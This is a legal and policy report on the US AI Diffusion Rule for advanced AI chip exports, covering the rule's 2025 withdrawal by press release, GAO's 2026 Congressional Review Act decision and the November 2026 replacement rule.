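# The Withdrawal of the US AI Diffusion Rule and the Guidance Issued in Its Place, 2025–2026

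## How US AI chip controls work and what the January 2025 rule would have added

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation that would have required a license or a license exception to export advanced AI chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025, under President Trump, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and published three guidance documents about AI chips the same day. But the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed most of it and added new restrictions.

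For the eighteen months in between, exporters had to work out their obligations from older controls, the guidance, and US deals with individual governments. The legal basis for all of this is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

### Licenses and the movements they cover

The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive items, and can require a license before anyone moves them, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of the US Congress. Each entry on the list has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the technical traits that bring a product under control and the destinations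 for which it needs a license.

A license requirement means that a seller must apply to BIS for permission before shipping. It can work like a ban, depending on the review policy BIS attaches to it. A seller can expect approval under a presumption of approval and almost certain denial under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review falls in between. BIS can change the review policy without changing the license requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but sellers still had to apply. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which allow a seller who meets the written conditions to ship without applying.

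These duties still apply after a chip leaves the United States. Sending a chip out of the country is an export, as when an American company ships servers to a data center in Malaysia. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, as when the data center ships the servers to China. Changing its end user or end use within one foreign country is a transfer (in-country) under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016). The data center would make such a transfer if it sold the servers to another company in Malaysia, or if it kept them and put the chips to a different end use. Under the definition that BIS (2016) adopted, an export that passes through other countries counts as an export to its final destination, so routing a shipment through a third country does not help the seller.

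Before 2025, BIS required licenses for AI chips mainly when they were going to China or other countries of concern, or to buyers anywhere in the world with headquarters in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS was concerned that even small numbers of chips could help a foreign military. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, addressed a different risk, that somebody could train a frontier AI model on very large clusters of chips in countries where chips could be sent without a license. BIS also pointed to press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in such countries.

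### How BIS identifies an AI chip

The entry for AI chips is ECCN 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave it its present two main paragraphs, .a for the most powerful chips and .b for a tier below. A chip falls under the entry if its performance is high enough, regardless of who makes it or what it is called.

The main number is total processing performance, or TPP. The full text of the entry, which BIS reprinted in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the formula:

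TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. Chip makers count each one as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

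Nvidia's H100, a data center chip introduced in 2022, has a rated speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore

989 × 16 = 15,824

or roughly 15,800. The line for paragraph .a is 4,800, so the H100 is more than three times over it.

BIS calculates TPP using a chip's speed on dense data. Nvidia also advertises a figure about twice as high, which assumes "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros, but BIS doesn't count that figure. Most AI chips work at several bit lengths, and BIS uses the highest resulting TPP. The H100's TPP is about the same at 8 bits as at 16, because the chip runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long.

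A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without it, a designer could stay under the 4,800 threshold by selling several small chips instead of one large one. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimeter die has a performance density of about 6.7, which puts it in paragraph .a even though its TPP is less than half the main threshold.

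| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Neither paragraph applies to chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the entry covers even gaming cards, though they may qualify for license exceptions.

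TPP is a crude measure because it counts peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, and a chip will not reach its peak if memory supplies data too slowly. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, separately covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacks beside the processor in an AI chip.

An advantage of TPP is that BIS can add it up across an order, a data center or a whole country and limit the total. One limit in the AI Diffusion Rule was 26.9 million TPP, equal to about 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The White House also put this limit at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule's larger limits are also very close to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that its drafters counted in H100s and then converted to TPP.

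### Chips made outside the United States

Most advanced chips come out of factories in Asia, so a law that covered only American-made goods would miss them. BIS reaches them with the foreign direct product rule, a provision that puts foreign-made items under US export law because US technology, software or equipment went into making them. There are several versions. The one for advanced computing, as BIS restated it in January 2025, comes down to three tests:

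1. How was the item made? Either it is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software from the United States.
2. What is it? It has to be a chip under 3A090, a computer containing one, or a closely related item.
3. Where is it going? The person dealing in it has to have "knowledge" that it is bound for a destination within the rule's scope.

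A chip designed by a company in Shanghai and made by a contract manufacturer in Taiwan can fall under US export controls even if no American firm ever owns or handles it. Advanced chip plants generally depend on American production tools, or on tools built with American technology, and one major piece of such equipment is enough to meet the first test. If the chip is also powerful enough to be covered by 3A090 and its destination is within scope, it is "subject to the EAR", and US law treats it much like a chip made in the United States.

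The three tests determine only whether a chip is subject to the EAR. If it is, whether it needs a license depends on the destination, end user and end use.

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS widened the destination test from the countries of concern for which the chips already needed a license to any location in the world. This change lasted longer than most of the rule's other provisions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope but removed the worldwide license requirement.

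### What counts as knowledge

The word "knowledge" in the third test has a special meaning in the EAR. BIS also uses the term in many end-use controls, which restrict an item because of what the buyer will do with it, and in General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur.

The EAR's definition of knowledge, which BIS quoted in full in a 2004 proposal to amend it, covers both positive knowledge of a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. A chip distributor who sees that a new customer's address belongs to a freight forwarder, and decides not to ask where the servers are going, could still meet this definition.

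In 2004 BIS wanted to add a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of "knowledge" and drop the words "high probability", which would have moved the test closer to carelessness. The definition in force still has the older wording, so a seller does not "know" something merely because a more careful company would have caught it. It is hard to say in advance where carelessness ends and avoidance begins. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS advises companies to look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances in a transaction that point to an improper destination, user or use.

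For years the "high probability" half of the definition mattered less in enforcement than on paper, but that has changed, according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025). In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution with BIS and the Justice Department over exports to China. The BIS part was based not just on what the company actually knew but also on what it had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability. This is a single settlement, not a court ruling, but it came two months after BIS issued guidance that relies on the same half of the definition.

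### What the AI Diffusion Rule contained

The rule extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to every destination, then loosened it by country.

Companies based in the United States or in any of 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have received chips in those places without a license. To use this new exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, they would have had to certify that they would not misuse the chips or pass them on. BIS would have kept its existing restrictions on Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which include China.

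Everywhere else, BIS capped computing power. Each country could receive 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, or up to double that if its government gave security assurances. A data center owner that passed a security review could become a "national validated end user", with a separate allowance rising to 5.064 billion TPP per country, about 320,000 H100s. Companies from the allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world. They could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

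Two more exceptions covered smaller needs. The Low Processing Performance exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception covered chips for development, production or storage, but not for training AI models.

The rule also created ECCN 4E091, the first US export control on model weights, which are the numbers an AI model learns in training. It covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. License applications to export these weights outside the allied countries would have faced a presumption of denial.

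### When it took effect

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and the Federal Register published it on January 15. Exporters had until January 15, 2026 to comply with three paragraphs of security requirements on storing model weights, and until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rest of the rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule had been in effect for four months when Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO gives the same sequence. News reports and law firm notes often inaccurately describe the rule as withdrawn "before it took effect".

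The difference had some practical effects. BIS told companies on its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the license exceptions and authorizations were available from publication, so that those able to move quickly could use them at once. Shipments would also count against the country caps well before May, starting on the effective date according to the rule but on January 1 according to the web page. When BIS reprinted the 3A090 entry in February 2025 to correct a mistake, the entry already listed a license requirement for "any destination worldwide".

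Commerce could tell its staff to ignore those words, but removing them from the regulations took another rule. That rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the AI Diffusion Rule as never enforced, which does not mean it was never in effect.

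## How Commerce withdrew the rule in May 2025

Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule over about ten days in May 2025, first in a statement to reporters and then in a press release, which it soon revised. None of these announcements changed the text of the regulations.

### From May 7 to May 16

On May 7, eight days before the compliance date, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration planned to rescind the rule. A BIS spokesperson confirmed the plan the same day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. The spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place.

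Commerce had apparently not decided what the simpler rule would be. Axios reported in *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) that new guidance would follow within a few months and that the new controls could be a rule or an executive order. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues reported in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Chip Controls and FTC Scrutinizes AI Claims* (2025) that a Commerce spokeswoman gave no timeline and indicated that the administration was still deciding on the best course.

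Axios expected the administration to scrap the rule on May 8. Commerce announced the withdrawal the following Tuesday in a press release, issued as a PDF dated May 12 and a web page dated May 13. The PDF's file name, which GAO cites, begins with "05.07", so Commerce may have started drafting it on May 7, the day of the spokesperson's statement.

In the web version of its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement rule "in the future". It gave no date for either.

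Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, had instructed BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and the instruction applied immediately. Commerce described it in a single sentence that gave no end date or exceptions. When the compliance date arrived two days later, the rule's text was unchanged, but the instruction not to enforce it was still in effect.

On May 16, the law firm Akin revised its client alert, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), to note that BIS had published an updated press release.

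### "Initiated" or "announced"

Commerce wrote in the PDF version of the release that it had "initiated" a rescission of the rule, and on the web page that it had "announced" one. GAO compared the two versions and called the difference subtle.

GAO treated the PDF and the web page as two formats of one release, but the law firms' alerts suggest that the web page is a later version of the text. Akin's summary, dated May 13, and Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* both use "initiated". Kirkland & Ellis and another law firm, Reed Smith, also told clients to expect a "Federal Register notice" formalizing the rescission, whereas Commerce promises "a regulation" on the web page. The web page most likely now carries the revised text under the original date. The revision also softened a line about Huawei's chips.

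If that is right, Commerce replaced the clearer verb with a vaguer one. "Initiated" means that something remains to be done, while "announced a rescission" could mean that the rescission had happened or was still to come. The headline, "Announces Rescission", was ambiguous in the same way, and reporters generally treated the matter as finished. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) said that Commerce "has rescinded" the rule, and the AP used the same words. Law firms were more careful. Reed Smith described an "intent to rescind", and Steptoe wrote that the administration "would rescind and replace" the rule.

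Commerce later described the May 2025 announcement in two ways. In its January 30, 2026 reply to GAO, it said it had only initiated a rescission, meaning that it had announced the start of a rulemaking but had taken no final action. In the November 2026 rule, BIS said it was formalizing a rescission that it had "announced in May 2025". The January account fits the record better, since Commerce also told GAO that it had not taken the steps needed for a formal rescission.

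### Commerce's reasons and the pressure behind them

Commerce justified the withdrawal in the release by saying that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" by burdening companies with new regulatory requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The countries where BIS would have capped computing power were commonly called the second tier.

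Commerce gave no figures for the burden on companies and named none of the offended governments. The complaint about tiers matches the rule's design, since a country's tier determined how many chips its companies could buy without a special authorization. But both objections concern the rule's method. In the same release, Kessler still promised to keep American AI technology "out of the hands of our adversaries", which had also been a large part of the Biden administration's purpose. According to Sokler and colleagues, the spokeswoman had also objected on May 7 that many in the industry thought the rule "unenforceable".

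Nvidia and other chip companies had fought the caps since the last weeks of the Biden administration. Axios reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Trump was about to visit, were lobbying hard for looser restrictions before the deadline. Seven Republican senators had asked Commerce on April 11 to withdraw the rule. They warned that it would push countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The AI developer Anthropic, however, had urged the government not to make its export rules too lenient.

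### The guidance issued the same day

BIS published three guidance documents alongside the press release. One covers the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. Another covers the use of US chips to train Chinese AI models, and the third lists warning signs that a buyer is diverting chips. The release mentions each document in one line. Because the documents are separate texts, GAO left them out of its decision on the release.

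In all three guidance documents, BIS interprets parts of the EAR that did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, such as General Prohibition 10 and the end-use controls, so the guidance would have had the same legal basis whether or not BIS rescinded the rule. Jenner & Block described the documents as "largely a restatement of existing policy". Kharon, a company that sells risk data for sanctions and export compliance, thought they suggested that the administration was taking "narrower aim at China's access" after giving up a worldwide system.

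### What a formal rescission takes

The AI Diffusion Rule had amended the EAR, which are part of the Code of Federal Regulations. To undo it, BIS had to amend them again by publishing a document in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. Such a document includes numbered instructions for which paragraphs to add, revise or remove, and the date each change takes effect.

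Export control law also requires the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees of any proposed amendment to the EAR before publication and explain the reasons for it (50 U.S.C. 4821(c)). The provision does not require a committee vote or set a waiting period.

BIS could not simply delete everything it had added in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced an older license requirement, which covered a list of country groups including China, with a worldwide one. Deleting the worldwide requirement without restoring the older one would have removed the destination-based requirement for China as well. When BIS did rescind the rule, it restored the older country groups, as Morrison Foerster notes. But BIS already had the old wording, so this alone would hardly have taken long.

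BIS did not publish such a document until November 19, 2026, 555 days after the date on the web page.

### Why it took eighteen months

One possible explanation is that federal rulemaking is slow. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), most agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments before issuing a final rule to repeal a regulation. This can easily take a year. GAO cited this procedure in a footnote when it noted that Commerce would have to take "various steps" to rescind and replace the rule.

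But BIS didn't have to follow it. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821(a), functions carried out under the Export Control Reform Act, apart from some penalty proceedings, are exempt from the APA's rulemaking requirements and its provisions on court review. The exemption from court review also weakens another possible explanation for moving slowly, that BIS expected a lawsuit and wanted a thorough record to defend.

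BIS had used the same freedom to issue the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, taking public comments only after publishing it. It could have withdrawn the rule just as quickly. Two other BIS rules from the period show how quickly it could act.

The first was the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. It extended the restrictions of the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need licenses to receive US goods, to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule for a year starting November 10, 41 days after publishing it. It did so through a final rule in the Federal Register (2025), citing section 4821(a), without waiting to consider the comments it had received. The same document included instructions for restoring the Affiliates Rule a year later.

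Even if the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule was not ready in May 2025, BIS could have used a few pages of legal text to suspend the old provisions for a year and tell exporters exactly which paragraphs no longer applied.

A second, even closer example came on January 15, 2026, when BIS changed its review policy for certain chips bound for China, again without prior notice and comment and with effect on the day of publication. It did so by amending section 742.6 of the EAR, which also contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. BIS revised the review policy attached to that requirement but left the requirement in place. Fifteen days later, Commerce told GAO that the rescission was still at an early stage.

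The delay was therefore either deliberate or the result of indecision. The most likely reason is that Commerce wanted to rescind and replace the rule at the same time but did not know what the replacement should be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on July 23, 2025 that the administration was still working on it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS eventually put the rescission and the new controls in one document, which fits this explanation.

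Members of Congress asked for different things. *Alford Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI*, a House letter of July 17, 2025, urged Lutnick to provide a "stable exporting structure" without going back to "Biden's tiers and caps". It proposed customer checks and security controls for technology designed to train frontier models, while letting other American technology flow freely. Two senators, one from each party, wanted Commerce to preserve the parts of the old rule that would have kept most AI infrastructure in the United States and imposed strong security requirements on data centers abroad, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*. They worried that foreign subsidies would draw AI infrastructure overseas.

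BIS also had to decide which parts of the old rule to keep. According to Morrison Foerster, in November 2026 it kept the license exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A full repeal in May 2025 would have removed both. That may have been a reason to wait, though BIS could have kept these two provisions and rescinded the rest early.

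Bargaining with other governments may have played a part. Jenner & Block thought that new AI export restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade talks and other negotiations. A worldwide license requirement that Commerce had suspended but not repealed might have provided similar leverage. This is conjecture, and the leverage would have been modest because Commerce had publicly rejected the requirement.

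Kessler's order also made it easy for Commerce to put off dealing with the legal text. Once BIS had stopped enforcing the rule, chip sellers no longer faced the caps they had lobbied against, though companies still lacked certainty.

### What lawyers told exporters

Few lawyers in May 2025 seem to have expected such a long gap. Jenner & Block wrote in its May 21 alert that Commerce planned to publish the formal notice "shortly". The firm did not know what the replacement would look like or when it would come. The possibilities it listed included a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers, targeted controls on chip-smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia, and a series of deals with individual governments. It advised companies not to read the repeal as a general loosening of chip export controls.

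Kirkland & Ellis told clients that the rules in place before the AI Diffusion Rule would continue to apply, including the license requirements for China and for subsidiaries of Chinese companies. This was sensible advice about how BIS would behave, but it oversimplified the regulations, because BIS had written the January 2025 amendments into the older text and had not removed them. The firm also warned that the replacement rule might impose license requirements beyond the earlier ones.

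According to Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await ‘diffusion rule’ successor* (2025), industry groups were still waiting for a successor to the rule in late August 2025, and one technology group had urged the administration to act quickly.

The uncertainty was greatest where the AI Diffusion Rule had written earlier BIS advice into the regulations. Companies could safely assume that BIS would not enforce the new country caps, but it was harder to tell whether BIS still endorsed passages that restated its pre-2025 advice to exporters. Morrison Foerster wrote in November 2026 that there had been "a lack of clarity" about the validity of such passages since the May 2025 announcement. After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Each exporter had to judge how far to rely on a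 press release that contradicted the published regulations.

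## Whether a press release could suspend the rule

On May 12, 2026, a year after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, GAO concluded that this policy was itself a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The decision (B-337935) did not end the policy, because GAO can only advise Congress, but it forced Commerce to explain in writing how a press release could set aside a regulation.

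### What the Congressional Review Act requires

GAO was applying the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under that act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. Congress can then overturn the rule by passing a joint resolution of disapproval.

The act makes such a resolution unusually hard to block in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024). Thirty senators can petition to take it out of committee, debate lasts at most ten hours, senators cannot amend it, and it needs only a simple majority to pass. The president must still sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. Once it becomes law, the rule is treated as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a later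 law authorizes it.

The act covers formal regulations as well as policy statements and guidance that an agency can issue without public comment. GAO has also applied it to memoranda and website announcements. So BIS may have had to notify Congress even though it was exempt from the usual rulemaking procedures.

Agencies often fail to submit these less formal statements, and without a submission the fast procedure never starts. Congress has worked around this by asking GAO whether a particular statement is a rule. If GAO finds that it is, a member has the opinion printed in the Congressional Record, and the Senate counts the date of printing as the date of submission. The act does not give GAO this role. By October 2024 Congress had disapproved 20 rules, but only one by this route, a consumer finance bulletin on car loans that it overturned in 2018.

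### Senator Warren's request and Commerce's reply

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO on November 19, 2025 whether the rescission announced in the press release was a rule under the act. Her letter is not public, according to Pillsbury. GAO asked Commerce for its legal views on December 15, and the department's general counsel replied on January 30, 2026.

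Commerce argued that the release was only the start of a rulemaking and so was not a final action. On non-enforcement, it said it had merely told the public how it intended to use its enforcement discretion. It also cited two immigration cases in which GAO had found that agencies did not have to submit changes in enforcement policy to Congress.

GAO considered the two parts of Commerce's announcement separately. It agreed with Commerce about the plan to rescind the rule, but disagreed about the instruction not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

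### Why the planned rescission was not ripe

GAO reviews only final actions under the act. A proposal does not count, because the agency may still change it. Commerce said it had not taken the steps needed to rescind and replace the rule, and GAO wrote in May that it was not aware of any such steps. GAO therefore found that the rescission was not ripe for review.

That account was out of date. On February 26, 2026, four weeks after Commerce's reply, the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). It was the same rulemaking under a new title, and the government's regulatory agenda had described its purpose as rescinding "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO would have reached the same result had it known, because BIS had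 published nothing and a draft under White House review is no more final than a plan.

### Why blanket non-enforcement was a rule

The Congressional Review Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule. A rule is an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or that describes how the agency works.

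GAO found that the non-enforcement policy met each part. Commerce had issued the statement using its own powers under the export control law, rather than passing on a decision by the president, whose actions the act does not cover. The policy applied to everyone subject to the AI Diffusion Rule and governed what BIS would do from then on. It also changed how the agency would use its discretion. GAO relied here on its 2017 opinion that an announcement about future enforcement can be a statement of policy. That opinion concerned the car loan bulletin that Congress later overturned.

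Commerce mainly objected that the policy was not final. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. Under that decision's test, an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and also determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. GAO answered that the test applies to whether a private party may sue, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress.

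This answer is only partly convincing, since GAO also requires finality and asks much the same questions to establish it. But it is unclear whether the court's test would have helped Commerce. Kessler's instruction applied at once and had no end date, so the decision about enforcement was complete even though the decision about a replacement was not. GAO contrasted the instruction with draft guidance that another Commerce agency had put out for comment and planned to revise. Commerce had not asked for comments on the instruction and did not identify any procedure in which it was a preliminary step. Commerce had a better case on the second half of the test, because it could say that a promise not to enforce a regulation does not change anyone's legal obligations. That argument came up again when GAO considered the exceptions.

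### The three exceptions

The act exempts rules of particular applicability, which address an identified party and its circumstances, and rules about agency management or personnel. GAO quickly dismissed both exceptions, and it was right to do so because the policy applied to a whole industry and mainly served to relieve that industry of regulation.

The last exception was a much closer question. It covers rules about how an agency organizes itself and does its work, as long as they do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or duties. GAO accepted that an instruction to enforcement staff was a rule about agency practice, so the outcome depended on its effect on exporters.

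Commerce relied on two precedents:

- In 2018 GAO exempted a Justice Department memorandum that told prosecutors to adopt "zero tolerance" toward illegal entry at the southern border. Earlier administrations had often not prosecuted these cases. GAO reasoned that illegal entry was already a crime and that the memorandum changed only how prosecutors used their resources.
- In 2023 GAO exempted the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end the Migrant Protection Protocols, under which it could send some migrants back to Mexico to await their immigration proceedings. Immigration law still determined who could stay in the country, and officials went back to deciding case by case.

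GAO distinguished both because the underlying law, and so the migrants' rights under it, had not changed. Taken alone, this distinction is weak, because the AI Diffusion Rule had not changed either, and GAO itself wrote that the rule remained legally in effect. Commerce could fairly argue that if an unchanged statute leaves obligations unchanged, an unchanged regulation does too.

The facts of the two cases support GAO's position better than its general formula does. The zero-tolerance memorandum directed prosecutors to enforce a law more strictly, so it gave nobody reason to think they could ignore the law. Ending the Migrant Protection Protocols restored case-by-case decisions, whereas Commerce replaced such decisions with a single answer for every exporter.

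GAO also discussed a third precedent, which is closer to what Commerce did. In 2023 the Education Department announced a twelve-month "On-Ramp" for people resuming student loan payments, during which it would not treat borrowers who missed payments as in default or report them to credit bureaus. GAO exempted that policy in 2024, although the policy also suspended penalties for a whole class of people. Payments remained due, interest continued to build up, the department told borrowers who could pay to do so, and the penalties were set to return after a year. Commerce set no date for penalties to return, and it described the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements in the past tense, saying they "would have" burdened companies.

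GAO relied most on its January 2026 decision about the National Credit Union Administration. That agency had announced in a press statement that certain credit unions no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees, and GAO found that this was a rule. The comparison is loose, because the credit union regulator had withdrawn the duty, whereas Commerce had left the duties in its regulations and promised not to enforce them. GAO answered that, in practice, the rights and obligations no longer applied.

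Commerce also undercut its own argument by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". That claim is hard to reconcile with its position that the policy has no substantial effect on outsiders. The Congressional Research Service notes that, before the act passed, one of its sponsors said this exception was for rules with only a "truly minor, incidental effect" on outsiders. Courts give limited weight to such remarks by individual legislators, however.

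On balance, GAO reached the better conclusion. The press release would have changed a company's decision about whether to ship chips to Malaysia without a license, as Commerce intended.

### Where enforcement discretion ends

GAO's decision doesn't stop BIS from choosing its cases, whether by giving smuggling priority over paperwork errors or by closing a weak case. GAO objected to BIS announcing in advance that it would not apply a published rule to anyone. For many policies between these two, it is uncertain whether the act would apply. The student loan precedent suggests that Commerce might have avoided the act by delaying penalties for a fixed period while telling exporters that the license requirement still applied. But that would have given chip companies much less than they wanted.

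Commerce could also have suspended the rule in the Federal Register, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. BIS submitted that suspension to Congress, and on March 5, 2026, Warren and ten other Democrats used the Congressional Review Act to challenge it in the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026), which reached the Senate calendar. By submitting it, BIS evidently accepted that suspending an export control rule could fall under the act. Its use of a press release for the AI Diffusion Rule avoided giving Congress the same chance to object.

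### What the decision could and could not do

GAO concluded that the policy had to go to Congress before it could take effect. Read literally, this means the policy had never been in effect. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, GAO's opinions do not bind agencies, and the Comptroller General, as an agent of Congress, has no constitutional power to execute the laws. A lawsuit would probably not have helped either, because the act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it, and most courts have refused to hear claims that an agency should have submitted a rule to Congress.

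It is also unclear what it would mean for a policy of inaction not to take effect. BIS officials could have kept declining to open cases, one at a time, with the same result. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected GAO's decision to have little practical effect because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, but thought the decision had added to the confusion about chip exports. Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would.

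The decision did give Congress a way to act. On May 18, 2026, Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026), without a speech. Under Senate practice, this opened the limited period in which members could introduce a disapproval resolution and use the fast-track procedure.

No resolution against the press release appears to have followed. Warren's next known step was a letter to Kessler on July 17, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), in which she complained that the "rescission" had opened loopholes in the chip controls. She demanded BIS's license records and its letters to companies under a provision of the export control law that gives senior committee members access to them. She did not mention a disapproval resolution. President Trump would very likely have vetoed one, but she had introduced the resolution on the Affiliates Rule even though he would very likely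 have vetoed that too. She may have thought the records would be more useful than a vote she expected to lose.

If Congress had enacted a disapproval, the non-enforcement policy would have been treated as if it had never existed. The AI Diffusion Rule would have bound exporters from May 15, 2025, with no official promise not to enforce it, and BIS could not have announced a policy that was "substantially the same". The act does not define that phrase, so opponents could have argued that rescinding the rule was the same policy in another form, which might have complicated the formal repeal. BIS would still have kept its discretion over individual cases.

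### An exporter who relied on the press release

An American company that shipped 5,000 H100s without a license to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia in July 2025 would have broken the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still in force even though BIS had publicly promised not to enforce it. The rule required a license because Malaysia was not among the 18 allies and partners and the order was far too large for the small-purchase exception. The controls from before 2025 would not have required one.

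In the press release, BIS did not say that unlicensed shipments were lawful. Kessler or a successor could at any time have withdrawn the instruction not to enforce the rule, and it did not cover the Justice Department, which prosecutes willful export violations.

Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. For the shipment to Malaysia, that period runs until July 2030, about a year and a half after the next president takes office. A new administration that disagreed with the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule could therefore, in theory, penalize companies for having ignored the rule.

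The data center in Malaysia, and an engineer who repairs its servers, could have been at risk along with the original seller, because General Prohibition 10 covers anyone who knowingly deals in an illegally exported chip. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told "bona fide operators" of data centers that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". The guidance was mainly about sales to companies with headquarters in China, however. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* took the passage about operators as apparent relief from General Prohibition 10, but noted that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator.

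Lawyers disagreed about how much GAO's decision mattered to such companies. Baker McKenzie thought it did not change the position of those exporting under the pre-2025 rules. Pillsbury was more cautious and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, though it agreed that companies had arguably relied on the press release.

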